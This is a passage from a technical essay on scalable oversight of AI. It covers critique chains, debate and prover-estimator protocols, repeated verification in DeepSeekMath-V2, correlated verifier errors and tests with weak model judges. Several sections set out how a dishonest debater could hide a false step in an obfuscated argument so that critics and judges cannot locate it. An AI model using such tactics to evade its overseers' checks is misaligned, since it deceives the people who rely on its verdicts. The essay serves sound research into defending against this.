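The judge can usually test the evidence when a critic reports a flaw, but has nothing to test when the critic reports none. The judge has to rely on some kind of no-flaw claim to accept any correct answer, so a protocol that can't handle these claims is useful only for rejecting answers.

### Forty successes and one failure

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40. That one failure proves that the formula has a flaw, but even the forty successes together couldn't prove that it had none, because that claim covers every whole number. They do prove the smaller claim that the formula works from 0 to 39, but only because they cover every case.

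The checks are lopsided in the same way. The judge can confirm the failure at n = 40 with one multiplication. At n = 39 the value is 1601, which is prime, and a judge confirming this by hand has to try dividing it by all twelve primes up to 37. Calling a number prime is a small no-flaw claim, since it means the number has no divisors other than 1 and itself.

Sometimes a single argument proves that no counterexample exists. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. But most such arguments are much longer, and the judge then has to treat the argument as a new answer and check it for flaws.

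The strength of the evidence from a run of successes depends on how the checker picked the cases. A checker who picks at random soon finds a counterexample, as calculated earlier, but one who checks 0 through 39 in order finds none.

### When the critic reports nothing

Suppose the first-order critic tries the formula up to n = 20 and writes "no flaw found". This accurately describes the search, so a second-order critic who checks the report for false statements finds none, the judge agrees, and the false answer passes. To show that the first critic missed a flaw, the second-order critic has to find n = 40, which the first critic failed to do. A critique of "no flaw found" is therefore another first-order critique, and about as hard as the first. The hope that each order of critique is easier to judge than the last doesn't apply here.

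The second critic's task may be a little easier if the first lists what it checked, since the second can then look elsewhere or recheck the doubtful parts. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) proposes a similar approach as future work, with an adversarial second pass over proof steps that the verifier has marked as verified.

In a debate, the opponent, Bob, rarely reports that an answer has no flaw, because he gains only when the answer fails. He presents the best objection he has found, and the judge rules on it. If the objection fails, the judge takes that as evidence that the answer is right. This inference can be wrong, as it can in a critique chain. But Bob has a reason to keep searching after n = 20, whereas a critic whose reward doesn't depend on the result can stop at any time.

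*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for doing economic theory with language models, says that a verifier that cannot find a flaw in a claim "only fails to refute it on the attempts made", and that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposer and the verifier accepted it. This limit applies to both critique chains and debate.

A failed search for flaws, like a critic's silence, is stronger evidence that an answer is sound when the critic catches real flaws more often. A developer can estimate how often a critic does this by testing it on answers with known flaws. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built datasets for such tests in *FindTheFlaws*. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and include expert notes on where the flawed solutions go wrong. They point out that studies of oversight have mostly tested whether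 judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether judges find the real flaw. This matters for debate because an opponent may win by finding real flaws or by making specious arguments. If it wins mostly with specious arguments, its defeat shows that the judge saw through them, which is weak evidence that the answer has no flaw.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 passes a proof

A critique chain can also repeat the search for flaws many times instead of relying on a motivated opponent. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2*, released in November 2025, is probably the fullest published example.

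The developers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score the proof. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so it received half the maximum reward for giving 0.5 to a proof with a fatal error.

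This reward left the verifier free to invent problems. The developers corrected this by adding a second-order critic, the meta-verifier, which rates the verifier's analyses. It gives 0 to an analysis whose reported defects are all unfounded, and 0.5 to one that mixes real and unfounded defects. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

But the meta-verifier reviews only reports of flaws. Under its instructions, it should accept an analysis that finds no errors as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious ones. A report of "no flaw" therefore gets the top rating almost automatically, and the verifier could have raised its average by reporting fewer problems. This is unlikely to explain the rise, because the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Still, the 0.96 measures only how rarely the verifier reports problems that don't exist, and doesn't account for real problems it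 misses.

During training on expert-scored proofs this gap does little harm, since a verifier that misses a flaw gives the wrong score and loses reward. New proofs have no expert score. To label them, the developers relied on repetition:

1. The verifier analyses the proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews each analysis that reports a problem m times. The report stands if most of these reviews confirm it.
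3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score.
4. If no report of a problem stands, the proof gets full marks.
5. The developers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

The fourth step labels an answer as flawless if repeated attempts to find a flaw fail. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The developers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

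They used the same idea to solve hard problems. The system started with 64 candidate proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best candidates to fix the problems it had found. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts judged that it fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs for these solved problems had all passed the 64 analyses. For the other problems, the system usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is decent evidence that passing all 64 analyses is a useful sign that a proof is correct in competition mathematics, which is also what the verifier was trained on.

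Having the second critic look for missed flaws too, the obvious way to close the gap, made almost no difference in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). *ScalePRM* generated data to train models that check mathematics solutions step by step, then scored the trained models on finding the first wrong step or recognising that there was none. When the training data came from the majority verdict of 16 checks by one model, the trained models scored 66.6, or 65.0 if they also had to explain their judgments. Adding a critique in which the same model looked for missed mistakes changed these scores to 66.9 and 63.7.

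### The arithmetic of repeated checks

In theory, repetition is very effective. As calculated earlier, 64 independent checks that each have a 10% chance of finding a flaw will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But repetition also produces more false criticism. If each check has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, a rule that rejects a proof after any objection would reject about 73% of correct proofs (1 − 0.98⁶⁴).

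This is why the chain needs critiques of critiques. Suppose a second-order critic upholds 90% of real objections and 5% of false ones. Each check produces a confirmed real objection 9% of the time and a confirmed false one 0.1% of the time. Over 64 checks, the chain rejects only about 6% of correct proofs and misses 0.2% of flaws.

The table compares this rule with others. Its last column drops the assumption that the checks can find every flaw. There, one flaw in twenty is invisible to the verifier, and the rest are slightly easier to find, so that the average stays at 10%.

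| Rule | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted if one flaw in twenty is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of 64 checks | Almost none | Almost all | Almost all |
| Reject on any objection in 64 checks | 73% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Reject on any confirmed objection in 64 checks | 6% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common, so it helps only with flaws that a single check finds more than half the time. If most checks miss the flaw, the majority verdict is to accept the proof.

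The labelling rule in *DeepSeekMath-V2* goes further by requiring k confirmed reports. With the same invented numbers and k = 2, it would wrongly mark down only 0.2% of correct proofs and set aside another 6%. It would set aside about 1.5% of flawed proofs and give full marks to 0.2%.

A false-alarm rate of 2% may be optimistic. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) searched for prompts that make small models better at finding errors, and with some of these prompts the models flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. At that rate, at least one of ten independent checks would flag 99% of correct proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) deals with false alarms much as DeepSeek does, by having one step propose errors and another validate them. The aim is to filter out invalid proofs while keeping the valid ones for a small number of human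 reviewers.

### Flaws that every check misses

The second-order critic removes most false alarms, but it can't do anything about a flaw that no first-order critic reports. If a share f of flaws is invisible to the verifier and each check finds any other flaw with probability d, the share that k checks miss is

f + (1 − f)(1 − d)ᵏ

Adding checks shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change f. In the table, f is 5%, so 64 checks miss about forty times as many flaws as the calculation that assumes independent checks predicts.

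A flaw that a verifier sometimes catches can still survive repeated checks more often than it would if the checks were independent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models each wrong answer as having its own probability of passing a check, so the wrong answers that survive the first few checks are mostly those likely to pass the next. In Han's main example, half of all answers are wrong, a check passes a wrong answer 30% of the time on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong. After ten checks, the figure is 1.8% instead of 0.0006%. These results come from calculations and simulations, not measurements of real verifiers.

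In a test by Kong and colleagues, repeated passes by a trained verifier mostly gave the same verdicts, right or wrong. They accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it. On 94 held-out proofs, one pass missed 23% of the flawed ones and eight passes still missed 15%. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the passes independent, eight would have missed less than 0.001%. One pass accepted 81.4% of the correct proofs and eight passes accepted 79.4%, whereas eight independent passes would have accepted about 19%.

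Reasoning errors and structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. GPT-5.5 made structural errors in only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs, yet it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors from other models. A model that rarely makes a kind of error can evidently still miss it in other models' proofs.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, nine such judges carry as much information as

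9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones, and no number of them could exceed about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these questions divide people as well, so proofs may turn out better. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found much the same on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with agreed answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.

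In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of 150 planted errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

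Han recommends checking with another model family, a software tool or outside evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. A developer can estimate the correlation from two verdicts on each of a set of known errors. The floor is much harder to measure, because ten verdicts per error are not enough to distinguish an error the verifier never catches from one it catches one time in a hundred. The test errors should be ones the author model made itself, because planted errors may be easier to spot.

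### Rejecting on any objection

The eight-pass rule is an example of pessimistic verification, which means running several checks and rejecting the proof if any of them reports an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on olympiad solutions in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Majority voting made almost no difference, but results with the pessimistic rule kept improving as they added checks.

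In their best version, the verifier checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini, on 1,000 graded solutions, this raised the share of flawed solutions caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct ones accepted from 92% to 85%. When they used this method to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers to the 2025 olympiad problems, the model scored 22 points out of 42. Repeating the whole-proof check 12 times cost more and led to a score of 17. That is only one run on six problems, but it suggests that checking different parts of a proof closely works better than rechecking the whole proof.

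Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the solutions that their method had rejected but graders had marked correct. Of GPT-5's 20 apparent false alarms, nine pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed, nine to minor slips, and only two were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Strong critics, unlike weak ones, can apparently get by with less second-order checking than the 73% figure suggests.

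The minor slips make it unclear what counts as a flaw. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions or notation. Their experts had separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Without such a standard, rejecting a proof whenever any check objects means holding it to the strictest reading among the checks.

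Adding checks can lower the share of accepted proofs that are correct. If half of all proofs are flawed, then with the 2% false-alarm rate and the invisible flaws from the table, about 88% of accepted proofs are correct after 40 checks, 84% after 64, and 26% after 200. This happens because each further check removes some correct proofs, while the proofs with invisible flaws stay. Han proves a more general result: in the long run, whether more checks help depends on whether answers that nearly always pass are more common among the right answers or the wrong ones, not on the verifier's average accuracy.

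The rule also needs a clear definition of an objection. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system built to work on an open problem about error-correcting codes. Three models from different companies had to approve any claimed proof. None of the 12 claimed proofs passed, but in 10 cases the system had recorded a rejection because the Claude verifier returned an error or a reply the software couldn't read. Those 10 proofs would have failed even if both other models had approved them, and nothing alerted the researchers while the system was running.

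Requiring the verifiers to agree seemed useful. The Gemini verifier approved three purported solutions to the open problem that the GPT verifier rejected. No expert has settled which verifier was right, but a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing verdict as an abstention and alerting the operator, so that nobody mistakes a malfunctioning check for a flaw in the answer.

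## Flaws that exist but cannot be located

Checking an answer many times helps only if some check has a realistic chance of finding the flaw. No check does in an obfuscated argument, where both sides know that one of the many steps is false but neither can feasibly work out which.

### A number with hidden factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and no publicly known method can feasibly find them. But a quick test can show that such a number is composite (not prime) without revealing its factors. Alice and Bob can therefore both know that RSA-2048 has factors without knowing what they are.

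Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, although it is the product of two primes. She splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, because the smaller prime factor is in one of the ranges. In a recursive debate, Bob picks a claim to dispute, Alice splits that range in two, and they repeat this until the judge has only one number to test. Picking the right range about a thousand times in a row would lead Bob to the factor, so if he could do this reliably, he could factor RSA-2048. He can't, so he guesses, and before long he disputes a true claim. Alice's later claims are then all true, because that range contains no divisor. The judge divides RSA-2048 by the last remaining number, gets a remainder, and Alice wins.

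In the earlier prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half to dispute. Irving and colleagues could assume this because they put no limit on the speakers' computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the problem using a similar example. It also considered Bob's best alternative, which is to present the primality test with a proof that the test works. Alice can answer that the proof has a mistake somewhere, though she can't find it. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater is sure that the other's contains an error but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be correct, and so will almost every step in Alice's.

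Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find one would be some evidence that the proof has no mistake. They were more worried by what happened when people debated physics problems.

### The same trick in ordinary arguments

The judges in these debates had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument on every physics question they studied. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if their answer is wrong. They assert the sub-claim and that it implies their answer, then defend both assertions the same way.

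To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that has even odds of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), and Bob doesn't know which. Alice can split each assertion in the same way, leaving one false statement in four, or one in 1,024 after ten rounds of splitting.

Honest physics arguments weren't much easier to judge. Two of them reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

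One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument was of this suspicious kind. Barnes replied that the reasons might be hard to justify to a judge, since an expert may only have a feeling, from doing many physics problems, that one approach will get messy and another won't.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw. Such a search would work if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

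### Whether it defeats a critique chain

Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem in amplification, where a model breaks a question into parts and combines the answers. They did not discuss critique chains, so extending their point to chains is an inference.

A first-order critic has to name a flaw, just as Bob does. Suppose the argument has about a million steps, one of them false, and the critic can only pick one at random. It will almost certainly attack a sound step, and once that criticism fails, the false answer passes, as the prime formula did in the earlier example. Even with 64 such critics, the chance that any of them picks the false step is only about 0.006%.

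The critic could instead report that the conclusion is false but that it can't tell which step is wrong. This would be true, but it would give the judge nothing to check. If the judge accepts such critiques, any critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one, but if the judge rejects them, obfuscated arguments get through. So critique chains and recursive debate both fail because someone has to locate the flaw and nobody can.

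A chain is safer if the author has written out every step. A model can read a million short steps and check each one, so a competent critic will find the false one. But it can't check "there is no divisor in this range", a single line that stands for more divisions than any computer could do. Obfuscation therefore threatens a chain when the author's steps stand for work that nobody has written down. The proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* mostly don't rely on such steps, so an error that its verifier misses is more likely due to the verifier's weakness than to obfuscation. Recursive debate is more exposed to obfuscation because it is designed to leave most of the argument unwritten.

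### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires full write-ups. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Alice can no longer just assert "no divisor in this range", because she would have to write out all the divisions.

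This is close to a critique chain with a single critic. When the system is in use, the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. If an author can write the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, one competent first-order critic is enough in theory. Second-order critics would be needed only if the judge misjudged single steps or the critic reported false flaws.

The protocol also covers steps on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. She excludes one and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

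The number of raters needed grows with K², where K limits how far the final result can move when all such judgments shift slightly, but it does not grow with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of ratings of the one disputed step.

The debaters have to produce and search the full argument, while the judge may need to read very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any yes-or-no question that a circuit of a million logic gates can answer, there is a debate that the judge can decide by inspecting about 23 bits. That result measures only how much the judge reads, so it doesn't address obfuscation, which is a problem for the debaters.

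### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten again, but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the current version of this protocol, which first appeared in 2025. It runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
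2. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims, using an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and applies the rule to it. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
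5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible divisors into ten ranges. Bob gives her claim a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one range contains a divisor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Every draw from these probabilities yields "not prime", which agrees with his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing. Bob now gives a probability of 90% to each of her ten sub-claims that a range contains no divisor. If she picks a true one, he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, he is off by one point, and then by a tenth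 of a point. Occasionally she will pick the range with the divisor and lose heavily, so on average she gains nothing. To beat Bob, she would have to know which of his probabilities are wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either.

Bob could give exactly the same estimates for a prime number. He would start with a probability of zero, which is as wrong as possible, and spread the error over ten estimates that are each off by only 10 percentage points. An honest Alice could point out only one of these small errors.

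To rule this out, the protocol assumes that honest arguments are stable. A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each level, so Bob loses as much reward for a small error further down as for the large one he started with. If an honest Alice can solve all the sub-claims and her breakdown is stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, while the reward for the last round alone can be as high as 1.

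Alice may lose even when she is right if her only argument is less stable than the protocol allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Buhl and colleagues say instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol gives no answer to such questions.

The guarantee against a lying Alice holds only on average over many questions. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so the researchers recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice. Their proof shows a good enough Bob exists, but the method it uses to construct him needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. This Bob's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, and for 99 it has 90 digits.

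The main theorem of the 2025 version mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is true given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and helped correct it in July 2026 by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

### Picking a sub-claim or objecting to fragility

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's probabilities with two possible moves:

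1. Alice gives an answer, breaks it into named sub-claims and marks each one true or false. Her marks must lead to her answer under the agreed rule, or she loses.
2. Bob works out how easily wrong marks could overturn the conclusion. If it is too fragile, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and Alice breaks it down in the same way.
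4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules on the last sub-claim. Alice wins if she marked it correctly.

#### Sixty-six papers or fifty

In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper. There are 99 published papers on the subject, and the paper's claim holds if a majority of them, at least 50, are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them support the claim.

Suppose she is wrong and at most 49 papers support the claim. Then at least 17 of the 66 papers she marked as supporting it don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of catching a false mark, even if he has no idea which marks are false. Ten independent picks would catch one about 95% of the time.

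Now suppose Alice marks only 50 papers as supporting. A single false mark would make her conclusion wrong, and a random pick would catch it only 2% of the time, so Bob may have to check all 50. The protocol instead lets him object that the argument is fragile.

Li and colleagues measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as the ρ in prover-estimator debate. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that achieves this. When 66 papers support the claim, it takes 17 errors to overturn it, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false mark.

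The same calculation for other numbers of papers shows how quickly a narrow majority becomes hard to check:

| Papers Alice marks as supporting | False marks needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false mark | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

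If the protocol allows a ρ of at most 4, Alice needs 66 supporting papers. If the true number is 60, her claim is correct, but she can't defend it with this argument.

The limit also means that Bob doesn't have to find the hidden factors. Alice's conclusion that RSA-2048 is prime depends on all ten ranges being free of divisors, so ρ is 10 and she loses immediately. She would need a different argument even for a number that really is prime.

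#### What each level costs

The judge may find it too hard to decide whether a paper is sound and supports the claim, so Alice has to break that question down too. If her original answer is wrong, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking a false sub-claim at the first level. If he does, he has the same chance at the next. With d levels, Bob catches Alice in a single run with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does.

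For three levels with ρ = 4, the minimum chance that one run catches a wrong answer is one in 64. At that chance, 64 runs would catch it only about 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 191 runs and reaching 99% takes 293, with one human judgment per run. That is far fewer than the 99³ = 970,299 judgments needed to search the full tree, which has 99 sub-claims at each step, but the number of runs needed grows about fourfold with each extra level.

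Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can ask for judgments but can't analyse how people reach them. In the three-level case, with ρ at 4 throughout, any checker needs at least 58 judgments to give the right verdict 95% of the time. This holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole tree. With fewer judgments, there is always some set of end points that would overturn the conclusion and that the checker is unlikely to look at, so a liar can put the errors there.

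The bound includes judgments Bob predicts as well as those he asks people for. But it assumes Bob has no other clue to where the errors are. A critic who recognises a bad paper from its methods section could do much better on that question, though there is no guarantee this would work on the next one.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each question, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

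### What this asks of a critique chain

Li and colleagues mention *DeepSeekMath-V2* as a debate-like method, but they don't work out what their results mean for such chains. The requirements below are therefore inferences from their protocol.

The author has to break the answer into named sub-claims, mark each one true or false, and state how they combine. Without this, the critic can't calculate how fragile the answer is. In the chains described so far, the author usually writes ordinary prose or a proof, and the critic decides what counts as a step.

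A recursive critique chain must let the critic object that an argument is fragile, even if the critic knows of no error. If Alice relies on 50 papers out of 99, the critic who raises this objection identifies no false statement, so many judges would call it unhelpful. The chain needs a rule that such an objection defeats the answer. The judge only has to count to assess the objection, and a second-order critic can rebut it only by showing that the count is wrong.

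When the argument isn't too fragile, the critic has to pick a sub-claim at random, using the calculated weights. A critic that always attacks the most suspicious-looking sub-claim may do better in practice, but an author could learn to make false sub-claims look ordinary. A developer can use both kinds of critic, since the runs are separate.

A second-order critic would then have to take over the author's marks and break down the chosen sub-claim, as Alice does, as well as judge whether the first critique was sound. A three-level debate has six texts, three breakdowns by Alice and three choices by Bob, so the equivalent chain runs to fifth-order critiques. Wen and colleagues tested third-order chains, which are long enough for only two levels.

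The chain also has to run many times, and deeper chains need more runs. With ρ = 4 and two levels, a single run may catch only one wrong answer in 16. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer that passes such a run is right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% before the run. Adding levels without adding runs therefore makes the chain's verdict weaker in the worst case, although each extra level makes the last question smaller.

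Much of this may not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how a weak checker can verify a single untrusted model's work by spot-checking it, provided that the result would survive a small share of wrong judgments. The result for the 66 papers would survive 16 wrong judgments. Their method needs a procedure fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to break down each claim as she goes. But in both cases much of the reliability comes from choosing at random what to check, so a critic's motives matter less than in ordinary debate. The critic only has to follow the rules, and a simple program could do the sampling.

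### Whether judges and tasks meet the assumptions

These guarantees assume that a person's judgment of a single sub-claim is correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and more runs make at least one mistake more likely. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims, a correct answer has about an 85% chance of failing at least one of 191 runs. The developer can tell an honest author from a dishonest one by whether it ever loses only if the judge's error rate is far below the one-in-64 chance of catching a liar in a single run.

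*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses this trade-off for human checkers and cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting an argument into small pieces doesn't necessarily make the pieces easy to judge.

A judge's errors also affect training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study models that learn the right answers only from a judge's verdicts on debates. They construct cases where the best learner makes ten mistakes in total if the judge is always right, but each misjudged debate can add on the order of ten more. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, a few wrong labels add far fewer mistakes. The debate cases are worst cases, and it is unclear how common they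 are in practice.

Another risk comes from showing judges only the last sub-claim. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could use the same term in different senses in different sub-claims. Each sub-claim might be true in the sense it uses while the whole argument is invalid, and a judge who saw only one of them couldn't notice. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions a separate copy of its opponent, can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

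It is an open question how many real tasks allow stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence on this blank in their safety case, and the papers on both newer protocols give examples but no measurements. Questions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as whether a drug works, are the most promising. Mathematical proofs are probably the worst case. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps of a proof, ρ is 100. Contracts and software can be nearly as fragile, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

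Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This redundancy protects against scattered errors of judgment, but redundancy doesn't make a fragile argument easier to check. Suppose an author gives three separate proofs of 100 steps each, any one of them sufficient. If the conclusion is false, each proof may contain just one false step, and checking one step at random still has only a 1% chance of finding an error.

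For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and using debate only for the less precise claims. That would remove many fragile arguments from the debate, but not all. Experts know some things, such as which research projects are promising, from experience with many cases, and there may be no step-by-step argument for them.

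## What tests of added critiques and rebuttals found

In 2026, three research teams tested how much a short exchange helps when ordinary models argue in front of a weaker one. The theory of debate doesn't predict this. The judge, also a model, saw an answer alone, an answer with a critique, or an answer with a critique and rebuttals. All three teams used tasks where a program can check the answer, so they knew when the judge was wrong.

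### One critique, one verdict

In their May paper, Elasky and colleagues used models without training them. A stronger model wrote an answer and then a critique of it, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. The judge saw the whole problem and answer, so the critic could help only by checking the answer better than the judge. In many earlier debate experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't.

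The gap in accuracy between speaker and judge varied a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In the larger Qwen pair, the speaker solved 73.7% of the programming problems and the judge 65.2%.

Most of the answers were right, so accuracy would favour a judge that accepts everything. The researchers used macro-F1 instead. For the answers that a judge accepts, precision is the share that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 score combines the two:

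F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second F1 score, calculated in the same way, covers the answers the judge rejects, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 score for rejections is zero.

In June the team added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models.

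| Task | Speakers / judge | Answer alone | Answer and author's defence | Answer and critique | Critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
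| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

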